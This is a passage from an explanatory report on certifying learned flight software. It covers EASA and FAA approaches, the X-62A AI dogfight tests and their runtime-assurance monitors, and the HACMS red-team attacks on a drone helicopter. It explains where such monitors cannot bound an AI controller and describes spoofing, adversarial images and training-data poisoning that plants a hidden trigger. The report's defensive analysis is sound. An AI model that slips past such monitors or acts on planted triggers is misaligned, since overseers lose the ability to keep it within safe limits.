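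An error rate per image also differs from a failure rate per flight hour. At ten images a second, one error per 1,000 images means 36 errors an hour. The software can filter out isolated errors by waiting until several images give the same result, but this doesn't help if the network consistently misses people under umbrellas.

Robustness needs its own checks, such as adding noise, blur or dirt to the images and seeing whether the outputs change. The proof tools used on ACAS Xu could help, and EASA is following their development as a possible means of compliance. EASA has also published the results of MLEAP, a two-year European project that looked for practical ways to show generalisation and robustness. The project's existence suggests that when EASA first wrote its objectives, it was unclear how a company could meet them.

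### From the trained network to the aircraft

Engineers normally train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. The conversion may round the weights or rearrange the arithmetic. If the network reports "clear" for any score above 0.5, a score of 0.503 in the laboratory could become 0.498 in the aircraft, and the network would no longer report "clear". EASA expects the developer to document each conversion and show that it hasn't made the network worse.

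From this point, the ordinary standards for software and electronics apply, and engineers can use them to show that the code carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. But Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't check at that level whether the installed network still behaves like the trained one, so they have to test it again in the complete system. If the processor later changes, engineers have to work out which evidence is still valid.

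Once the drone is in service, EASA would have the company track measurable indicators of performance, look for deviations and keep records for investigators. Improvements have to go through training on the ground and a controlled update. This partly solves the rainy city problem, because the company could notice that wet paving was far more common in its images than in the test set.

Monitoring is harder when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. People labelled every image in the test set with the right answer, but nobody labels the images from an ordinary delivery. If the network misses a person and nothing bad happens, the flight will look normal in the records. The company could have people review a random sample, but at an error rate of one in 1,000, they would look at about 1,000 images for each mistake they found.

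### The FAA starts with applications

The FAA set out its own plan in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it, while the FAA works through individual projects and intends to generalise later. The FAA wants applicants to use existing rules wherever they can, begin with functions that can do little harm, and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It will start with "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, and leave "learning" AI, which keeps changing, for later. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

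The main example so far is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to airline pilots. It replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot can ignore bad advice. The company described the network's operating conditions, data, training and test results to the FAA, and they agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved "issue paper". Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the requirements.

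The agreement shows that a learned component can pass the existing certification process. It shows little about autonomy, since the network advises a pilot on a decision with little effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues had already found that level D avoids the hardest requirement, which is linking detailed requirements to code.

EASA and the FAA both want fixed networks, low-criticality uses at first, and evidence tied to stated operating conditions, but they differ on the main focus of that evidence. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished product. It wants each applicant to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to input changes, and its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain.

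### Whether a good process is enough

There is a good case for extending process standards to machine learning. Regulators already approve conventional software based on how it was developed rather than on a measured failure rate. Many of the mistakes in building a neural network occur in the data and training, which a reviewer can inspect. For example, a missing category of images is much easier to find in a data specification than in a million weights. If regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept the same standard, a manufacturer also needs to do the work only once. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could cost enough to keep machine learning out of aircraft.

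The objection is that a careful process doesn't limit what the finished network can do. Learning assurance produces weights that nobody can read and has almost no service record, whereas DO-178C produces code that engineers can read, and decades of safe flying suggest that it works. Two teams could follow the same learning assurance process with the same images, start training from different random weights, and satisfy every objective about data and documentation, yet produce networks that fail on different inputs.

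The ED-324 committee replies that the standard is also based on performance, because it sets requirements for the model's accuracy. This is a fair answer to the charge that the standard only checks paperwork. But the limits of the Hoeffding calculation apply both to performance tests and to the measurements the FAA prefers. Neither approach can give a dependable error rate for conditions unlike the test data.

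The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, this would exclude Level 3 and most large neural networks. EASA instead asks for technically detailed explanations for engineers and investigators, and brief, timely ones for operators. If the developer can't fully explain a network, EASA expects other safety measures to compensate. These measures matter more at Level 3B because there is no operator to receive an explanation during the flight.

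According to mefby's summary, EASA also proposes in Issue 03 that an AI system with a demonstrated net benefit to safety could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Traditionally, certification is based on what happens when a system fails and ignores the accidents it prevents when it works. The proposal is reasonable for a network that warns pilots of obstacles they would otherwise hit, but the benefit is hard to demonstrate beforehand. EASA would let developers collect data in "shadow operations", where the AI runs during real flights. If the AI only observes, these flights can show whether it would have spotted an obstacle, but they can't fully show where its own manoeuvres would have led.

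For now, regulators protect against unpredictable networks mainly by limiting the harm they can do. The first issue of ED-324 goes no higher than level C, and EASA also initially excludes levels A and B. The committee has no agreed guidance for those levels, which would normally apply to a network whose mistakes alone could bring down an aircraft full of people. A designer who wants to give a network that much control has to find another way to keep its mistakes from causing accidents, such as a conventional monitor that can take over.

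## The X-62A test jet and monitors that override an AI pilot

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. The US Air Force relied on such a monitor when it let learned software fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter. The jet belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California, whose engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft.

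### The dogfight flights

An upgrade in 2022 allowed a learned program, called an agent, to control the jet in place of a pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes 12 flights that December in which agents manoeuvred against simulated opponents. Some agents came from the laboratory's own programme and others from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences between simulated and real flight.

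The ACE agents learned to fight by trial and error in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots there, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added structural limits before the live dogfights.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The official account is Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The AI agents began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the two jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, declined to say who won,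 and told reporters that the purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat (Defense One, 2024).

Two safety pilots rode in the X-62A and could disconnect the agent at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The jet also had an automatic system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s, which the engineers left unchanged. According to The Air Current, this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was therefore "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

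The flights are weak evidence of reliability. By the 3/*n* rule, 21 flights without a failure would only rule out failure rates above one in seven flights. The evidence for any one agent is weaker still, because engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Kohler also gives no count of automatic trips, which would show how often an agent approached a limit.

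The flights are better evidence for the test method. The safety trips stayed the same while the agents changed, so the evidence for the trips remained valid after each software update, unlike a delivery drone's flight record. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems.

The X-62A tests did not amount to certification. Colonel James Valpiani, who then commanded the school, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

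### A crewed jet as a stand-in

An agent does much the same work whether or not anyone is in the cockpit. It receives data about its own aircraft and its opponent, and returns commands. The X-62A can also imitate an uncrewed aircraft such as the MQ-20, a jet-powered drone, so engineers can test an agent before they have a drone for it. If the agent flies badly, the safety pilots take over and fly the aircraft home. The Air Force plans to apply the lessons to its drone wingmen.

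In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the school and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade simulated missiles, then flew at least five of them on about half a dozen flights. Aerospace America reports that one agent, needing to turn left, banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A drone would have no crew aboard, but engineers would want to know whether its structure and fuel system could handle the maneuver.

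The X-62A evidence applies less well to a drone's safety system. When the X-62A's safety system trips, a trained pilot on board can work out what went wrong and land. A drone needs either an automatic recovery or a data link that still works at that moment.

The test conditions were also easier than combat. The X-62A flights lacked real sensors, uncooperative opponents and enemy interference, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot. The Air Force has since partly addressed the lack of real sensors. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Aerospace Testing International. A parallel campaign tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaching limits its user has set.

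DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot aboard can change between human and AI control with a switch. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general at DARPA, said many hard questions remained about the trustworthiness of AI in combat.

### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered runtime assurance with a design called Simplex. Simplex has four parts, and the X-62A has an equivalent of each.

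| Part | What it does | On the X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Carries out the task | The learned agent |
| Trusted monitor | Checks how close the vehicle is to a limit | Safety trips |
| Backup controller | Returns the vehicle to a safe state | Automatic stabilisation, then a safety pilot |
| Switching rule | Decides when control changes hands | Disconnects the agent near a limit; the crew restart it |

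The switching rule is the hardest part to design, because a vehicle can be within every limit and still be certain to break one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits.

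Suppose a jet must not go below a certain altitude, its floor. It is descending at 50 m/s, and in a pull-up it can reduce that speed by 20 m/s every second. The pull-up begins half a second after the monitor orders it. During the delay the jet descends 50 × 0.5 = 25 m. Stopping the descent then takes

*v*² / (2*a*) = 50² / (2 × 20) = 62.5 m

The monitor must override the agent at least 87.5 m above the floor. This margin depends heavily on speed, and at 100 m/s the same jet would need 300 m.

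The calculation uses no information about the agent, so the jet would stay above the floor whether it was flown by a neural network, a human pilot or a program full of mistakes, provided the numbers for the aircraft are right. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the controller, and that the proof doesn't get harder as the controller gets more complex.

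Many vehicles have no simple formula for the switching point, so the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre several times a second, starting from the vehicle's current position and speed, and take over when the simulated manoeuvre only just succeeds. Simulating further ahead lets the controller use more of the safe region, but it also gives small errors in the model more time to grow.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the agent. If they return it as soon as the jet is clear of the boundary, an agent that is still commanding a descent will immediately dive again, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Many systems therefore complete the recovery before returning control, or wait for a person to restart the agent.

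### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a gradual correction. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the vehicle's state *x*, which includes its position and speed. The safe set consists of every state in which *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The vehicle may approach the limit quickly when *h* is large, but it must approach more slowly as *h* shrinks, and *h* may not fall below zero. If *h* starts at 100 and α is 0.5 per second, *h* will be at least about 61 after one second and about 37 after two.

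For the descending jet, let *z* be its height above the floor and *v* its speed of descent. A suitable function is

*h* = *z* − 25 − *v*²/40

The 25 m covers the half-second delay at speeds up to 50 m/s, and *v*²/40 is the stopping distance. If the jet pulls up at *a* m/s² while descending at 50 m/s, *h* changes at −50 + 2.5*a* m/s. The table shows the weakest pull-up the filter would allow at several heights, with α still at 0.5.

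| Height above floor | *h* | Fastest permitted fall in *h* | Minimum pull-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187.5 m | 100 m | 50 m/s | None |
| 147.5 m | 60 m | 30 m/s | 8 m/s² |
| 107.5 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | 16 m/s² |
| 87.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 20 m/s² |

At 87.5 m, the filter requires the same full pull-up as the Simplex monitor, but it starts correcting the descent 100 m higher. If the agent commands too weak a pull-up, the filter normally substitutes the closest permitted command. Raising α to 2 would delay the first correction until 112.5 m, and the correction would then have to increase much faster.

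### Flight tests with a rebellious pilot

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They flew their system, Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. Guardrails monitored a human pilot, whom the researchers told to try to break the limits.

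Guardrails uses a variant of the method that needs less computing. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and sets *h* to the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β determines how early the backup begins to noticeably affect the aircraft. λ rises from almost zero far from a limit, where the pilot flies normally, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. For example, if λ is 0.8 and the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a forbidden area while the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, the weighted commands cancel out and the aircraft doesn't roll.

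| Limit | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Brief overshoots by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Climbed at the ceiling, then dived at the floor | Stayed inside, with a mild bouncing motion |
| A virtual fence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Turned parallel to the fence and stayed out |
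| Fence, floor and load together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Respected the fence and floor; slight load overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the load briefly exceeded its limit. They trace the overshoots to their model, which simplified how the aircraft responds to a command. The model also treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind. A margin of a fraction of a g would have absorbed the error, but engineers can set that margin only after measuring the model's error. A barrier-function proof applies only to the model, much like the proofs about ACAS Xu.

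A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is in some ways a harsher test than an agent that makes mistakes. But software can reverse its commands faster than a human hand can, and the flights did not test this. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) partly fills the gap with a detailed simulation of the X-62A flown by a neural network. A filter based on a much simpler model of the aircraft still produced the necessary evasive manoeuvre. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent repetition with an AI pilot would be valuable.

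### A standard, and a proof of the monitor

The standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It recommends ways to "safely bound" the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, such as neural networks. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe the two versions as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. They consider runtime assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

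The approach fits existing rules well. Under MIL-STD-882E, a dependable monitor can keep a neural network out of the most critical software class, so the monitor and backup need the most evidence instead. These are usually short programs with readable rules, the kind of software DO-178C was written for.

The monitor's own code also has to be correct. NASA engineers write some monitors in a specialised language called Copilot, which a compiler translates into C. The compiler could produce faulty C code even from a correct rule. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks each translation. The tool tries to prove that the C code raises the same alarms as the original description for every possible sequence of inputs.

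The tool exposed several faults in the compiler, which the developers fixed. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, whereas the Copilot language gives 0. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed could have treated a drone in level flight as climbing. NASA's Langley Research Center has since flown drones with monitors checked this way. The monitors warn of dangerous changes, such as engaging the autopilot without a GPS signal.

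Scott and colleagues still have to trust other software, including the compiler that turns C into machine code. Their proof also doesn't cover validation, which someone else must do. For the descending jet, the proof could show that the code orders a pull-up at exactly 87.5 m. But if a heavy load reduced the jet's pull-up acceleration from 20 to 15 m/s², the jet would need about 108 m, and the correct code would act too late.

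### When safety means stopping

An overcautious monitor can make a vehicle safe but useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with simulated driverless cars. It starts from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program checks laser measurements for obstacles that the learned driver has missed and stops the car if one is close enough to matter.

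The conventional program can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for obstacles the car would safely pass. Bansal and colleagues let it use the lane markings that the learned driver detected. With these markings, it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. The researchers made the learned driver miss an obstacle and ran each case ten times.

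| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Safety standards normally forbid a trusted monitor from using information from an untrusted component. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the lane detector is correct and independent of the obstacle detector, so that a fault in one can't cause a fault in the other. They correctly argue that a car that misdetects lane markings is unsafe anyway, but the new design can protect the car less well than the old one if both detectors fail together.

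The assumption that the two detectors fail independently is a strong one, because both were parts of one neural network and used the same camera and laser data. Fog could affect both at once, just as rain blocked both airspeed sensors on Watchkeeper. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the sensors work. It also assumes that obstacles don't move.

The monitor can also alert the planning software to a missed obstacle, so that the software can plan a new route before the monitor has to brake. In a different simulator, cars with this feature completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in their lane. All ten Synergistic Simplex runs in the original simulator had ended in a stop, but the two sets of runs used different driving software and aren't directly comparable.

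In combat, a jet may need to fly very low to escape a missile, and a filter that begins correcting 100 m early could get it shot down. Singletary and colleagues saw Guardrails intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. They could make it intervene later only by letting the backup take over more abruptly.

### What a monitor cannot bound

Even a perfect monitor can fail if it receives a wrong measurement. If the descending jet's altimeter read 30 m too high, the monitor would order the pull-up at a true height of 57.5 m, and the jet would still be descending at about 35 m/s when it passed through the floor.

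Even when engineers can detect a faulty sensor, they have to decide how the monitor should respond. Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground, does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is sensible with a pilot aboard, but it would leave an autonomous drone unprotected. Many monitors need only height, speed and position, which redundant conventional instruments can measure. This redundancy works well for enforcing an altitude floor, but it helps less with avoiding cables and pedestrians, which the monitor must first detect.

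The monitor also needs a safe backup action. A car can stop, and a drone with rotors can hover or land. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, though only until it runs out of fuel or another aircraft arrives. Dogfights leave very little time for any backup to work. If 1,200 mph was the two jets' closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet between them in about 1.1 seconds, and a half-second delay would have used up nearly half of that time. A collision monitor also depends on assumptions about what the other pilot will do. In training, rules can keep the aircraft far enough apart for the backup to work, but an enemy has no reason to follow them.

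Engineers cannot write a formula for the boundary of some goals. To keep two aircraft at least 30 m apart, they can set *h* to the distance between them in metres minus 30, but no such formula exists for whether a vehicle on the ground is a lawful target. A neural network could score this, but the monitor would then depend on the kind of component it was supposed to guard against.

The War Zone reports that the X-62A's safety trips also cover the use of weapons. Rules like these can confine an attack to a permitted area or require a person's approval. A drone could still attack an ambulance inside the permitted area, and a person who relies on the drone's identification might approve the attack.

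Supporters of runtime assurance can fairly say that it was never meant to judge such decisions. If a monitor reliably prevents collisions and structural damage, testers can spend more of their time on how the agent chooses its actions. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. This division of labour suits a delivery drone, whose worst accidents are mostly collisions, better than an armed drone, which could do its worst harm while staying within every limit the monitor enforces.

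## The Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and security against attack

A runtime monitor protects an aircraft only while the monitor's code is intact. An attacker who can rewrite that code, or send commands that appear to come from the crew, may be able to crash the aircraft no matter how well designed the monitor is. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), DARPA tried to block such attacks by rebuilding the software of existing vehicles around a small core with a mathematical proof of correctness.

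The largest aircraft in the programme was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Its mission computer exchanges messages with the ground station and runs the camera. A separate flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls.

DARPA first hired professional hackers, known as a red team, to attack the original helicopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke in within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues). DARPA's *HACMS* states that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to attack.

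The rebuilding took three phases of 18 months each. Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. The red team returned after every phase.

### Partitions and the seL4 kernel

The original mission computer ran one large program on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part could reach the rest. The new design divides the software into partitions. Each partition has its own memory and can communicate with the others only through channels the designers listed.

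The kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, enforces these divisions. HACMS used seL4, a very small kernel that leaves most of an operating system's usual work to programs running on top of it. A program on seL4 can't act on the rest of the system without a capability, a record that names an object and the operations allowed on it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a program can't forge one.

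Researchers have proved that the kernel's C code behaves only as its specification allows. They have also proved that no partition can gain more authority than the designers' policy gives it, or change data that the policy doesn't let it change. These results hold whatever program runs inside the partition, including one that an attacker wrote. Engineers therefore don't have to inspect the camera software to know what it can reach, just as they don't have to inspect an AI pilot to know when a monitor will override it.

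The policy still has to be a good one. The table applies Klein and colleagues' analysis to three parts of the mission computer.

| If an attacker controls | The worst the attacker can do | What protects the flight commands |
|---|---|---|
| The camera software | Send false data to the mission manager | The mission manager checks the data |
| The network software | Add or alter network messages | Forged messages fail the cryptographic check |
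| The cryptographic component | Approve any command | Nothing, because the design trusts this part |

A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong setting could create a vulnerability. A tool called CAmkES generates the settings from a diagram of the partitions, along with a proof that the settings match the diagram.

Boeing's engineers made the change in stages. They first ran the old mission software unmodified in a single partition, which added no security but gave them a working starting point. They then split it up and rewrote the critical pieces. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux but put it in its own partition because they expected it to have weaknesses.

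Partitions let through the messages a component is supposed to receive, so parsers have to guard against harmful ones. Parsers are the routines that turn incoming data into a form a program can use. If a message gives its route length as 40 waypoints but contains only four, a faulty parser might keep reading into the memory that follows. DARPA attributes a significant fraction of successful hacks to parser faults of this general kind. A verified parser accepts only messages that match a complete description of the format. The engineers also wrote the critical components in Ivory, a language designed to rule out the most common memory errors.

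A parser can't check whether a properly formed command is wise. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may order anything, even a crash, since a military crew might have a reason to destroy its own aircraft. They acknowledge that there is no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity.

### What the attackers could reach

The red team received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and finished programs, which is far more help than most real attackers have. DARPA gave them six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter, and they failed to break into its systems. DARPA then gave them full control of the camera partition, as if they had already broken into it, but they could not escape that partition.

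In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with test pilots aboard, during cyberattacks from two sources. One attack came from a compromised maintenance device and was meant to disable the camera. Its malicious software got into the data-logging partition but could not spread from there.

The other attack simulated a dishonest supplier by altering the camera software to send the helicopter a false point to circle, outside its permitted area. The partitions could not stop this, because the camera was allowed to send such points. The helicopter stayed inside the area because Boeing had added a geofence, a check that compares the helicopter's position and speed with a boundary and makes it hold its position before it crosses. Stopping this attack therefore required this runtime monitor as well as the proved kernel, which kept the attacker from tampering with the monitor.

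In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team judged the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. It found no memory corruption or broken isolation in the formally verified components. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to break into the quadcopter too.

An attacker with more money or time than the red team might find a vulnerability it missed. The result is still impressive, because the same kind of team broke into the original helicopter in less than an hour but failed to break into the modified one in six weeks, even with the source code.

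### How much the team proved, and at what cost

Most of the helicopter's software was never proved correct. The proofs cover the kernel, which is about 8,700 lines of C, and some of the code that connects the partitions. The original mission software alone had 87,000 lines.

Klein and colleagues put the effort for seL4 at two person-years to design and write it and 18 to prove it. A comparable kernel without proofs took six person-years, so seL4 took 3.3 times the effort. They estimate that the highest grade of conventional security certification would have taken more than 45.9 person-years. At the kernel's rate, proving 87,000 lines would take about 180 person-years, and probably more because large programs have more interactions. Dividing the system into partitions avoids most of that work. A new system that fits the design can reuse the existing proofs, reducing the proof effort to person-weeks.

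The HACMS team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. The money paid for the research and tools as well as the vehicles, so the total is a poor guide to what a second helicopter would cost.

Even the kernel proofs did not fully cover the aircraft that flew. At the time, the full chain of proofs, down to the code the processor executes, was current only for one family of ARM processors, but the helicopter's mission computer had an x86 processor. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. A tool called Resolute used the design model to generate much of the assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. However, the argument that the whole system was secure remained partly informal.

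The proofs also did not cover timing. When one program reads from memory, it changes what the processor keeps in its fast cache, and another program may detect that its own reads have slowed. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that information can leak this way even when neither program can read the other's memory. Researchers are working on "time protection", which would prevent such leaks.

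### False inputs to correct software

The HACMS proofs concern who can change the software and send it commands. An attacker who does neither can still change what the vehicle perceives.

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. A drone can usually detect jamming, which drowns out those signals. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, and the receiver may keep reporting a position with no sign of an error.

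Suppose a drone is on its planned track, but false signals make its reported position 200 m too far east. Its autopilot correctly steers west until the reported position is back on the track, which leaves the drone 200 m west of it. If a geofence lies 150 m west of the track, the drone is now 50 m outside. The geofence software still calculates a margin of 150 m, even if its code has been proved correct.

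Little Bird's partitions would not prevent an attack through its navigation sensors. Cofer and colleagues accepted an operating system on the flight computer that had not been proved correct, because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world. But the flight computer also reads the navigation sensors, and anyone with a transmitter can send signals to them.

A drone can check satellite navigation against other sources, such as cameras or an inertial system, which tracks position by measuring acceleration. Because the inertial estimate drifts, the check has to tolerate some disagreement, and a false position within that tolerance raises no alarm. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone.

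**Learned perception.** An attacker can also design a sign, a marking or a pattern of light to make a neural network misread a scene. A simplified network shows why small changes can be enough. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports an obstacle if the total is above zero. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and an image scores 0.5, changing each pixel by only 0.01 can lower the score to −0.5, so the network no longer reports the obstacle.

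If random noise changes each pixel by 0.01 in either direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If someone chooses the direction of each change to match its weight, all the effects add up, and the total falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The score drops to −0.5, and the network no longer detects the obstacle. The chosen changes are no larger than the noise, but their effect is 100 times greater. The software's arithmetic is correct, and a test with noisy images would have suggested that the network was robust. Proof tools can rule out such changes around a particular image, but not yet for every scene a camera might capture.

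Someone who can alter the training images may need only a few of them to teach a network that a particular mark means "clear", and the network may behave normally until it sees that mark. In the garden example, 6,900 test images without an error ruled out an error rate above one in 1,000. If none of those images contains the mark, they provide no evidence about what the network does when the mark appears. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, their labels might be wrong in the same way, and the test could count the mistake as a correct answer. A proved kernel will protect the trained weights from tampering, but it won't fix weights that were already corrupted by the training data.

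Partitions limit the damage from a dishonest supplier only if the supplier's product is in a partition that the design doesn't trust. The camera software was in such a partition, but if the same supplier had provided the cryptographic component or the processor, the attacker would already have been inside the trusted part of the system. An update with a genuine signature can still contain malicious code if the attacker had access to the supplier's development system.

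### Why failure rates mislead against an attacker

Flight hours, test images and simulations measure how often something goes wrong under a given mix of conditions, but an attacker can choose the conditions.

Suppose a drone makes ten decisions a second, and its software fails in one in a billion of the situations it normally meets. It will fail about once every 27,800 hours. A company that flies 3,000 test hours has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and the drone could be safe enough for many uses. But that failure rate applies only to normal operation. An attacker who discovers how to create a situation that triggers the failure can cause it at will, on every drone that runs the same software.

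Identical backup receivers add little protection, because one false signal affects them all. Different kinds of sensor are a better defence, since an attacker has to make them all give false readings that agree.

Security evidence can also become outdated even when the machine hasn't changed. A motor wears out gradually, but a software vulnerability can go from unknown to public in a day. Fixing it quickly improves security but makes safety harder to demonstrate, because the new version has no flight record.

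Safety and security conflict in some design choices. If a drone rejects every command that fails a cryptographic check, forgers can't control it, but a fault in the keys could lock out the real crew during an emergency. A second radio makes the crew less likely to lose contact, but it also gives an attacker another way to reach the drone. Safety and security engineers who work separately could each approve a change that undermines the other's argument.

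Proofs are better evidence of security against attack than failure rates are, because they also cover the cases an attacker would choose. The attacker will instead look for an assumption the engineers made, such as that the position signal is genuine, and try to make it false.

### What the rules require

The main civil standard for aircraft security is DO-326A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-202A. It sets out a process that runs alongside the safety analysis. The applicant identifies everything that outsiders could connect to or send data through, works out how an attack could lead to each dangerous failure, and uses the safety analysis to rate the severity. The applicant then judges how difficult the attack would be, rather than calculating a failure rate for it, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable.

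The standard covers malicious software and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. It dates from 2014, and its process has no specific step for checking training data or testing a neural network against images designed to deceive it. An applicant could add these steps, but would have to agree with the authority on the method.

*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), goes further on testing. It took effect on 25 February and applies to all the department's systems, including early prototypes. Teams independent of the developers must carry out the tests, using current threat intelligence and the methods of realistic adversaries. They must examine what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once, which would seem extremely unlikely in a safety analysis that assumes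 faults are independent. They also test whether the system can detect an attack, contain it and recover in time to complete its mission.

The department requires this testing before every decision to authorise a system, throughout its life. New software, newly discovered weaknesses, new methods of attack and changes in the supply chain all require a fresh assessment, so a drone can need retesting even if it hasn't changed. This suits security much better than a single certificate, but it will be expensive. Programme managers have to pay for realistic test facilities for as long as the system exists, and for disposable test equipment where an attack might destroy something.

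Protection of navigation from jamming and spoofing (gap A8) is less settled. ANSI places it in the "most critical" group, alongside cybersecurity, yet the latest update in the entry dates from March 2024. The entry suggests that drones and crewed aircraft probably need similar protection, but recommends checking this. It also calls for research into stronger defences and a review of the size and cost of existing equipment, which matter more on a small drone. In a November 2025 comment on the related navigation gap, a Department of Homeland Security contributor suggested that drones whose failure could endanger life may need several navigation methods that can be checked against one another.

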